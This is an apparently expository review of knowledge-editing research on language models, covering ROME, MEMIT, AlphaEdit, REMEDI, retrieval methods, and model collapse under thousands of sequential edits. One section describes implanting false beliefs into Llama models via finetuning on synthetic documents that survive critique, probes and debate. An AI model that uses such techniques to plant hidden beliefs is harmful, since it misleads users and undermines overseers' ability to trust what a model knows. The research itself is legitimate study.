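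The ordinary transformers are a weak baseline because they never learned to combine facts in new ways and may have memorized the two-step answers separately. But Niu also trained models that run the same few layers four times. These did learn to combine facts, yet edits to them carried over only 4–30% of the time. Edits seem to carry over better when the model has a place that an editor can change separately from the rest and that every step of the computation uses. Ordinary language models have no such place, although Niu doesn't claim that his results extend to them.

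### Mined rules and overlapping representations

Writing tests of an edit's consequences by hand is slow. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. Their program finds regularities in a database of facts, and a language model turns them into questions. For example, if an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's nationality from British to Australian, the rule that spouses share a nationality produces a question about her husband's.

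The tests covered three sizes of GPT-2 and scored each answer out of 100 by its word overlap with the correct one. The gap between edited facts and their consequences was largest for fine-tuning in GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on the facts and 0.5 on the consequences. ROME scored 10.2 and 6.1 in the same model.

I don't think this benchmark adds much to the results from 2023. The scores are very low, and a method that edits individual neurons shows the opposite pattern, with 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on the consequences. A model that has barely learned the new facts can't be deriving much from them, so the higher score probably reflects things it already knew, though Moteu Ngoli and colleagues read it as good generalization. One of the published samples just asks for Carl Sagan's occupation. The rules are also only tendencies, since Hobson's husband could stay British if she became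 Australian.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, use "ripple effects" differently, to mean the unintended changes that an edit causes to other facts. Their method, CLaRE, predicts these changes before the edit. It computes the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states, each taken at the last token of the fact's subject in the deepest layer that causal tracing identifies.

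Baser and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models, with five editing methods. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how far the model's output scores moved for the other. The rank correlation between similarity and movement was 0.80–0.92, compared with 0.39–0.69 for an earlier method based on gradients. These figures may be somewhat high, because they chose the pairs to cover a wide range of movements, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis also found a correlation of only 0.62–0.71 for Llama 3.

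Still, the pattern fits ROME's formula, which predicts leakage between overlapping keys. In GPT-J, for example, the hidden state for Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with the hidden states for 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. In one large cluster of similar facts, 88% of the links joined facts about different subjects.

Weight edits therefore spread to facts about subjects with similar representations, which aren't necessarily the facts that the edit implies. Changing one actor's citizenship may alter what the model outputs about another actor but not what it outputs about the first actor's passport.

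### How deeply does a model hold an implanted fact?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked for more than correct answers to chain questions. They wanted to know whether an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training, and they measured this "belief depth" in three ways:

- **Generality:** does the model use the fact in tasks where it matters only indirectly?
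- **Robustness:** does the model stick to the fact when someone challenges it?
- **Internal representation:** do the hidden states for the fact look like those for true statements?

The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. Others were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The rest were plausible false claims about events before or after the model's training cutoff. For each false fact, they wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true.

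They compared three ways of implanting the facts. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts per fact, and they kept the best one. For weight editing, they broke each description into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT. For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the false fact, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They then trained Llama to predict these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

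One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous answers didn't count. Prompted and finetuned models used the false facts widely, except for the egregious facts, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use the false facts.

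The researchers directly challenged prompted and finetuned models in three ways. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the false fact, and had a second model argue with it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while finetuned models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model that it was true.

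The egregious facts were less stable. A model finetuned on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones and applied them to the implanted facts. After prompting or finetuning, the probes usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. A harder test let the probes learn from examples of implanted falsehoods. The researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model, trained probes on all topics but one, and tested them on the one left out. These probes detected most of the falsehoods. Of the claims implanted by finetuning, they missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

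However, a probe's ability to detect an edited fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. Part of one such probe responded to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have picked up on their style.

### Why documents might do what a local edit doesn't

ROME and MEMIT change the model so that it completes one short statement as intended. Training on forty thousand documents has to improve the model's predictions in many contexts, such as a recipe, an equipment catalog and a kitchen safety manual that each mention baking temperature in a different way. If a fact reaches the output along several paths, this training should change more of them than ROME or MEMIT does.

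An experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the same description. More variety made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but it greatly improved the results for indirect consequences.

The model may also get this result by recalling consequences it has read instead of working them out. The descriptions of the false worlds include some of their implications, so a varied set of documents probably states more of the consequences outright. Recall can't easily explain the most distant effects, such as the false law of gravity changing an estimate of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. But these tests can't show how much of the generality comes from inference.

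Slocum and colleagues found that finetuning with rank-one updates, the kind ROME makes, also worked well if they trained on the documents ten times, so the size of the update doesn't seem to be the deciding factor. In the documents, consistency and clear statements of the false fact mattered more than citations of credible people and institutions, which made little difference.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts with a subject and an object. A sentence about the margin of a vote on abortion in Kansas doesn't have that form. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently help. Finetuning also has drawbacks. It needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to implant most false facts. Without the web pages and a special tag at the start of each document, the model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated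 questions.

### Models that reason about the edit

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives an edited fact more chances to affect the conclusion, but it also gives the model more chances to detect an inconsistency.

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that take pictures as well as text. In one example, the picture shows the Central Library of UNAM, the national university in Mexico City, and the edit identifies the building as Brasenose College, Oxford. When the researchers fed the model the new answer and scored its prediction of each token, the edit looked almost perfect. But the model identified the library when it wrote freely, pointed out the contradiction and rejected the edit.

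They then supplied the edited fact in the prompt, used a new photograph of the same subject, and counted how often the model gave the new answer and based its reasoning on that fact.

| Model | Picture fits the edit | Picture contradicts the edit |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, no written reasoning | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Vision-R1, written reasoning | 57.2% | 10.8% |

After its weights were edited with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or a method called WISE, Vision-R1 never produced its reasoning in the proper format. It still got some answers right, but even LoRA, the best of these methods, succeeded only 43% of the time when the picture contradicted the edit.

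Huang and colleagues count the rejections as failures because the editor asked for the change. But a model that is shown a photograph of a famous library and does not call it an Oxford college is reasoning well. The test shows that these models weigh an edit against other evidence, which makes them harder to control by editing but helps users who want accurate answers.

The paper's own system, CRANE, retrieves the relevant edit and adds it to the prompt. The model was trained to state what the picture shows, write a word such as "however" and then answer according to the edit. It then followed the edit in 96.9% of cases where the picture contradicted it. In multi-step questions with the same kind of contradiction, the model's reasoning used the edited fact just as often, but its final answer was right only 40.8% of the time. Edits also affected the reasoning or the answer in about a third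 of unrelated picture questions.

Something similar happens in text-only models. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a reasoning model can produce the right next token after a weight edit, but its reasoning often then returns to the outdated fact. Sometimes the model keeps its reasoning coherent by making up a plausible explanation.

False facts implanted by finetuning on documents withstood reasoning better. Slocum and colleagues implanted six in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically about possible contradictions. Thinking for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had almost no effect on how often it gave the false answer. In one case, the model recalled that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on the false answer, 450°F. So although reasoning can expose shallow edits, it doesn't reliably correct deeper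 ones like these.

### Are the right consequences well defined?

All these tests depend on knowing what should follow from an edit, and Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows. Editing a model's beliefs is a version of what philosophers call belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information. Decades of work on this problem haven't produced an agreed solution.

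One of their examples is an edit stating that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Are both now American, both Canadian, or both something else? In a Bayesian treatment, the answer depends on what the model believed before. Suppose it gave Trudeau a 1 in 1,000 chance of being American and Obama a 1 in 10,000 chance of being Canadian. If we treat these as independent and ignore other countries, the odds after the edit are

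$$\frac{P(\text{both American})}{P(\text{both Canadian})} = \frac{0.9999 \times 0.001}{0.0001 \times 0.999} \approx 10.$$

The model should then assign a probability of about 91% to both being American. If the two initial chances were equal, it should assign 50%. Hase and colleagues know of no earlier editing work that took a model's background beliefs into account when judging its conclusions.

Other edits have consequences that are too numerous or too strange to list. For example, if the edited fact is that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it. The consequences of more modest facts can also be hard to work out. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

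One reply is that many edits have clear consequences. If the prime minister changes, the prime minister's spouse changes too, and Prince Roger Nelson has the same siblings as Prince because they are the same person. Edited models fail many tests of this kind, and they can't be excused on philosophical grounds. I find this a convincing defense of MQuAKE and most of RippleEdits, but not of rules such as the one about married couples' nationalities.

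When an edit is a true update, we can also check its consequences against the facts, such as whom Sunak married, without a theory of possible worlds. Much of the difficulty arises because researchers usually test with false statements. Hase and colleagues suggest using events from after a model's training instead. They also point out that tests that replace truths with falsehoods show little about how well a method corrects errors.

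An editor who does want a false fact can also specify the rest of the world in which it is true. Slocum and colleagues did this with their long descriptions, partly so that they could decide questions such as whether a different law of gravity changes the length of the year. This makes the problem manageable, but the editor has to supply many of the consequences.

Hase and colleagues responded by building a setting in which the right answer exists. They trained a language model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world where, for instance, people who studied at a school of architecture are more likely to be architects. A Bayesian model fitted to the same data gave the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from these, so the edits failed even though their consequences were well defined.

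A harder objection is that a language model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. It learned from text by millions of authors, and it may reproduce different authors' views in different contexts. Training a model to give truthful answers probably makes it more consistent, but nobody knows by how much. This objection would explain why the model used the false law of gravity in physics problems but rejected it in a critique. If the objection is right, an edit could change what the model writes in one context but not in others, and a better formula for changing the weights wouldn't necessarily fix that.

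## What happens after thousands of edits?

Most tests of an edit's consequences change only one fact or a few at a time. But keeping a model up to date by editing it requires changing thousands of facts over time.

An editor who has all the facts at once can insert them in one batch with MEMIT. When facts arrive over time, the editor has to edit sequentially, and each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have changed.

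Errors can accumulate across MEMIT edits because its formula keeps a layer's outputs for old keys close to what they were just before each edit. If earlier edits have shifted those outputs, the formula preserves the shifted versions, and nothing moves the model back toward its original state. If each edit shifts some unrelated output by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then 10,000 edits shift it by about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\varepsilon = 100\varepsilon$ when the shifts point in random directions, and by $10{,}000\varepsilon$ when they all point the same way.

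*The Mirage of Model Editing* reports that, with up to 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, MEMIT did best when it received all the facts in one batch. Its success rate fell sharply as the batches got smaller. The researchers also inserted 100 facts in five batches of 20, retesting the earlier batches each time. The model answered most of the first batch correctly until later batches overwrote it. The edits in each new batch also succeeded less often than those in the batch before.

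### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

In 2024, two groups showed that sequential editing can quickly ruin a model. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to make 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J one after another, and repeated this with four sets of facts. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, somewhere between the 100th and 1,000th edits, a single edit disabled the model. It lost almost all the earlier edits, could no longer do the language tasks, and began to fail on new edits. These disabling edits moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. Models edited with MEMIT went through the same two phases.

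A single edit can ruin a model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add to GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model then wrote nonsense. They collected CounterFact edits that had this effect and applied them in sequence. With nearly every combination of editing method and model, the model collapsed within a few dozen edits.

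Locality, the usual measure of side effects, can miss a model's collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of an Apple product to Microsoft. The edited model got a perfect locality score but only 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 50%. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto. That model got a locality score of zero but still scored 71% on the same test.

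Yang and colleagues recommend checking perplexity instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model gives each token of ordinary text, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Perplexity was 6,275 after the Microsoft edit and 68 after the Vanderbilt edit.

Some of ROME's sudden collapses seem to come from a flaw in its original code, which computed keys inconsistently. But correcting the flaw didn't prevent failure over long sequences of edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* used the corrected version to make 1,000 edits, one at a time, to each of three models. Afterward, none of the models answered more than 0.1% of the edited questions correctly.

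### Representation shattering

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) used a small artificial world to study why changing one fact can damage so many others. They arranged 2,048 made-up entities in three rings, each containing every entity in a different random order. Each fact in this world is that one entity lies one, two, three or four steps from another, in a particular direction on a particular ring.

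They trained a two-layer transformer on these facts. It recalled them with 94–99% accuracy and could also infer relations that the training text had never stated separately. Its hidden states for the entities formed a ring too, so it had apparently learned the overall structure as well as the individual facts.

They then used ROME to give the model false answers. When the new answer was one step from the true one, accuracy on facts that ROME was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 percentage points. At two steps it fell by 67 points, and at three by about 75. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average.

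To measure the damage inside the model, they compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit. If $D_0$ is the table of distances in the original model and $D_*$ the table in the edited one, the distortion is

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert D_0 \rVert_F},$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Among the correcting edits, this number accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. It also rose with the distance of the false answer, and in pictures of the worst cases, the ring was gone.

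In the proposed mechanism, a ring lets a model represent many facts at once, because an entity's position determines all its neighbors. To give one entity a distant neighbor, ROME has to move that entity's representation a long way. The entities share the same weights, so the edit moves other representations too, and the model then makes errors on facts that depend on those positions.

Llama 3 8B represents the months of the year in a ring. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. As the false answers went from one month away from the correct answer to three, the ring became more distorted and the model did worse on a general reasoning test.

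Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the errors. A tiny transformer may also be unusually fragile, since it has little capacity to store facts separately. If distance matters in real models as it did here, tests with CounterFact's unlikely answers probably overstate the damage from many true updates.

### AlphaEdit: editing along unused directions

If an edit does damage by changing directions that other facts use, it might help to change only directions that they don't use. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, built a method on this idea:

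1. Run the model on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and stack the keys as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, as for MEMIT.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. If an eigenvector $x$ has eigenvalue zero, then $\lVert K_0^\top x \rVert^2 = x^\top K_0K_0^\top x = 0$, so none of the stored keys has any component along $x$.
3. Put these unused directions into a matrix $\hat U$ and form the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$.
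4. Replace the weight change $\Delta$ with $\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$, we get $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$, and the layer's output for every stored key stays the same.

The program no longer has to trade new facts against old ones, so it drops MEMIT's penalty for disturbing $K_0$. It chooses $\Delta$ to minimize

$$\lVert (W + \Delta P)K - V \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2,$$

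where $K$ and $V$ hold the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys from earlier edits. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. With $R = V - WK$, the solution is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + KK^\top P + I)^{-1}.$$

In a three-dimensional example, suppose the stored keys are $(2, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$. Only the third axis is unused, so the projection $P$ keeps the third entry of a vector and sets the others to zero. To make a change $r$ at the new key $(1, 1, 1)$, the edit adds $r$ times the input's third entry to the output (ignoring the penalty on the size of the change). This changes the output for the new key by $r$ and leaves the outputs for the stored keys unchanged, because their third entries are zero.

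But suppose another subject, missing from the Wikipedia sample, has the key $(1, 0, 1)$. It also gets the full change. A later edit can't give this subject a different answer without overwriting the first edit, because the two keys are identical after the projection. In general, $m$ unused directions allow at most $m$ independent changes.

Directions in real models are rarely completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Each edit can therefore still slightly change the layer's outputs for stored keys.

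They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in a row, in batches of 100.

| Model and method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 635 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 | 622 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 |

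Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 36.7% from the projection. Llama's scores on six general language tests stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits, while with other methods they fell close to zero by 2,000. But specificity in Llama fell by more than 20 points, so the guarantee for stored keys doesn't extend to all the neighboring facts that CounterFact tests.

### Later tests of AlphaEdit

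Suresh and Hariharan reran the published code in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). They got almost the same efficacy, generalization and specificity, but did not reproduce the fluent text. For Llama 3 8B, the score for consistency with the new facts was 3.4, compared with the 32.4 that Fang and colleagues reported.

Part of the problem was a function in the code that mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing it with a standard function brought the unedited models' consistency scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or another bug was responsible.

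Results in newer models were mixed. AlphaEdit worked very well in Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and only a four-point loss of specificity, but efficacy reached just 45% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the method's assumption that a change in the weights passes directly into the residual stream. AlphaEdit also failed in Phi-3, but the test may not have worked for that model, because the unedited Phi-3 already scored close to 50% on every measure.

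Suresh and Hariharan then continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy was 48–49% in all four models they tested, which is about chance. At 10,000, it was still about 48% in two of the models but had risen to 69% in Llama 3 8B and 98% in GPT-J. It is odd for a ruined model to recover with more editing, and they leave open whether the recovery is real.

Llama 3 8B's decline is clearer on the general tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, its score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On a reading test with yes-or-no questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after the 5,000th edit. The model also got worse at refusing unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that sound unsafe. GPT-J declined much less, but its scores were lower to begin with. AlphaEdit therefore delays the damage, by thousands of edits in some models, but doesn't prevent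 it.

### How realistic scoring changes the results

The usual scoring overstates how often even single edits succeed. *The Mirage of Model Editing* introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets. The researchers edited models to correct their wrong answers and scored the results under both usual and realistic conditions. Single edits succeeded about 96% of the time under the usual scoring, averaged over editing methods and models. In a first test on Llama-2-7B-chat, realistic scoring gave only 38.5%.

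The usual scoring uses teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer. The tester also stops the output at the length of the correct answer and gives partial credit for each matching token.

The researchers changed these choices one at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | WISE (%) |
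|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Add ordinary task instructions to the prompt | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a language model judge the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing hid many errors, but for ROME and MEMIT the largest drop came from letting the model finish its answer, as it would for a user. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. Some repeated it over and over, and others contradicted it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

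After 1,000 edits made one at a time, MEMIT's success rate under realistic scoring was 0.2% or less in all three models. A form of fine-tuning did best, averaging about 40%, but it ruined most answers to unrelated questions.

### Newer methods

Another way to limit the damage is to protect different directions, and REVIVE, a method from 2026, takes this approach. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, break a weight matrix into parts using the singular value decomposition,

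$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part detects one input direction $v_i$ and writes one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$.

Keeping only the strongest directions in Llama 3 8B's matrices, which made up 5% of the total strength, preserved about 63% of the model's performance on general language tests. Random changes of a fixed size did the most harm along these directions and almost none along the weak ones.

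They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds. The model held up for about 10 rounds and had collapsed by the 20th, when its strongest directions had turned almost 90 degrees from where they began. REVIVE removes every part of an edit that reads from or writes to the strongest directions. If the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the $k$ strongest output and input directions, the edit becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,\Delta\,(I - V_kV_k^\top).$$

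AlphaEdit restricts only which inputs an edit responds to, while REVIVE also restricts what the edit can write. With REVIVE added, MEMIT still had 83% efficacy on zsRE after 10,000 sequential edits to Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE with up to 20,000 edits.

Other methods don't change the model's weights. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from a small number of active features. It traces which features contribute to the old answer, changes the vectors that some of them output, and stores the changes separately. It applies an edit only when the features active for a new prompt overlap enough with those stored for the edit. Models kept their performance on MMLU and a set of grade-school math problems after 3,000 sequential edits.

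*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) describes LightEdit, which stores each new fact as text. A small model, trained to select the stored facts relevant to a question, runs first. LightEdit then adds those facts to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first token of the old answer. If no stored fact is relevant, the original model answers the question unaided. In the paper's sequential test on CounterFact, LightEdit gave the new answer 99.7% of the time and left 97.8% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 71.4% and 53.3% for AlphaEdit.

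*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* also found that retrieval beat every method that changes weights. After sequential edits to a reasoning model, SCR, a simple retrieval system, correctly answered 90% of questions about the edited facts, compared with 46% for AlphaEdit, and 45% of questions about the consequences of those facts, compared with 8%. Retrieval is a faster way to add a fact than changing weights, but each answer takes longer because the program has to search and the model has to process a longer prompt.

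### Is the damage unavoidable?

The same paper, from June 2026, offers a theoretical reason to expect damage from any method that edits weights. Take a layer's hidden states for $n$ inputs and find their principal directions, ordered from the most variation to the least. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, hidden states typically vary by $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ along it. An edit that shifts a hidden state by $c_k$ in that direction therefore causes a relative change of

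$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

The argument assumes that hidden states vary very little in some directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the principal directions stay roughly fixed over a short run of edits. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 100 million times the smallest. A shift of a given size is therefore about 100 million times as large, relative to normal variation, in the weakest direction as in the strongest. If $T$ edits all push the same way, the relative change grows $T$-fold.

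The mathematics is correct but proves little about the model's behavior. $R_k$ is large in weak directions because its definition divides by a small number, and those directions may have little effect on later layers. Shafran and Geva found that a model's output is sensitive to only about 1% of the directions in the residual stream. REVIVE also works by moving edits into weak directions, but these are directions in the weight matrix, not the hidden states, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

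During sequential editing, larger relative changes went with lower success rates, which the researchers present as evidence that the distortion matters. The rank correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit, which is not statistically significant. Even the strong correlations could arise because both quantities get worse as edits accumulate.

The assumption that directions stay fixed also fails in long sequences of edits, where the weak directions drift quickly. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that the real damage could be worse than the formula predicts. They call the theory a hypothesis that experiments could refute, and say that weight editing may still work under careful constraints.

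### Judging which documents to believe

Many deployed models answer from both their weights and documents that a search program retrieves. When the two disagree, the model has to favor one. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) tested whether editing affects this choice for unedited facts.

Anand made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then showed it passages about 174 facts with different subjects. Some passages agreed with the model's original answer. Others gave a different answer, presented as a genuine update, as a plain false claim or with an unsupported appeal to authority. For each conflicting passage, the log odds

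$$A = \log P(\text{passage's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

show which answer the model favors and how strongly. Before editing, these scores varied widely from fact to fact. With the plain false claims, their spread fell by 36% after editing with a cautious form of LoRA and by 38% after MEMIT, so the model distinguished less sharply between cases.

This matters if a system accepts only the model's most confident decisions. Anand ranked the decisions by the size of $A$, plotted the error rate as the system accepted more of them, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means confidence is a worse guide to accuracy.

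To check whether changing the weights at random would have the same effect, he added random changes of matching size to the same layers. He also tried larger random changes, up to a level that badly damaged the model.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Increase in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random, matched in size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.107 |
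| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| Random, strongest | 37.25 | 26.0 | 0.088 |

MEMIT is a more convincing case than the LoRA result Anand emphasizes. MEMIT barely changed the MMLU score or perplexity, yet it impaired the model's judgment more than random changes that ruined the MMLU score. Anand emphasizes LoRA because it left the MMLU score unchanged, but it tripled perplexity, and random changes that raised perplexity almost as much caused most of the same increase in area.

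LoRA generally made the model more likely to stick to its remembered answer, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept the passage. Correcting for a general bias toward memory or the passage would therefore not restore the model's lost ability to judge between them.

In a test with a real search program, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.4% after MEMIT and to 47.1% after LoRA. The test was deliberately hard. Every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one, whereas ordinary searches would produce fewer conflicts.

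AlphaEdit did much worse. After 1,000 edits, the model scored 27.5% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, although every edit still counted as successful. Anand used the published settings but estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have weakened AlphaEdit's protection.

The harm can also depend on the order of the edits. Anand made the same 1,000 LoRA edits to Mistral-7B in three different orders, and the increase in area ranged from 0.047 to 0.149.

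## Hernandez et al.: turning a sentence into an edit of a hidden state

Hernandez et al. introduced REMEDI, a method that changes one hidden state during a single run of the model. The change does not last beyond that run, so it cannot interfere with the next edit.

MEMIT also starts from an edit to a hidden state, but it finds that edit by gradient descent, separately for each fact. Hernandez and colleagues optimize only once, to train a single map that turns an attribute described in words, such as "plays the oboe", into a vector to add to the hidden state.

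### From a phrase to a vector

Suppose the prompt is "John went to work at" and the user wants the model to treat John as an oboist. The program first runs the model on a sentence containing "plays the oboe" and averages the hidden states of those words. This average, $h_{\text{attr}}$, is the model's own encoding of the attribute. The program then multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$, adds a learned vector $b$, and adds the result to the hidden state at "John" in one layer:

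$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b.$$

The rest of the network runs as usual. If the edit works, the model continues with something like "the concert hall".

One could get $W$ and $b$ by training a probe to tell whether an entity has an attribute. Hernandez and colleagues decided against this because a probe can find information that has no effect on the output. They train the map on the model's output instead. Let $p_z$ be the model's predictions with $z$ in place. The loss is

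$$-\log p_z(\text{new}) \;+\; \lambda_1 \log p_z(\text{old}) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big).$$

- The first term makes the new completion more likely.
- The second makes the old completion less likely. This matters when the model strongly associates the entity with something else, as it associates London Bridge with London.
- The third compares the edited and unedited predictions for the tokens between the entity's name and the answer. Without it, the map could learn vectors that make the model produce the new answer everywhere.

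For factual edits, Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda_1 = 1$, so the first two terms add up to $-\log\big(p_z(\text{new})/p_z(\text{old})\big)$. Efficacy on CounterFact also compares these two probabilities, so training optimizes almost exactly what the test measures.

Concept algebra removes a concept's old value before inserting the new one, whereas REMEDI only adds. To override an old fact, the added vector has to outweigh it, which may be why the vectors for factual edits are so long. They were much longer than the hidden states they changed, and an edited hidden state was sometimes more than twice as long as before. Hernandez and colleagues suggest another reason, that a long vector attracts the attention of later layers. For people known only by a first name, who have no old occupation to override, the vectors were short relative to the hidden states. (Those edits were in a later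 layer, though, where hidden states were much longer to begin with.)

### Correcting occupations

The example of Anita, whom GPT-J described as a nurse despite her law office, comes from the first experiment. Hernandez and colleagues took one sentence from each of 10,000 online biographies, usually skipping the opening sentence because it often names the occupation. They trained the map on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. They used the biographical sentence as the attribute for each edit, so the edit added no information that the prompt didn't already contain.

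They also tested prompts that gave only the person's name. The table shows how often the model ranked the right occupation first among 28.

| Model | Biography in prompt, no edit | Biography in prompt, REMEDI | Name only, no edit | Name only, REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7.9% | 8.4% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-J | 55% | 71% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B | 71% | 72% | 4% | 64% |

The edits barely changed GPT-J's fluency. The name-only results show that one vector can encode much of the information in a sentence about a person's work. In GPT-J, adding the vector worked better than putting the sentence in the prompt.

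That comparison favors REMEDI, however, because its map was trained on 5,000 biographies with the correct occupations and could learn which phrases go with which jobs. GPT-J had no such training. A fairer baseline would be GPT-J fine-tuned on the same 5,000 examples. The results for Llama also suggest that the method has little to correct once a model uses its prompt well. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 handles most of their examples without an edit.

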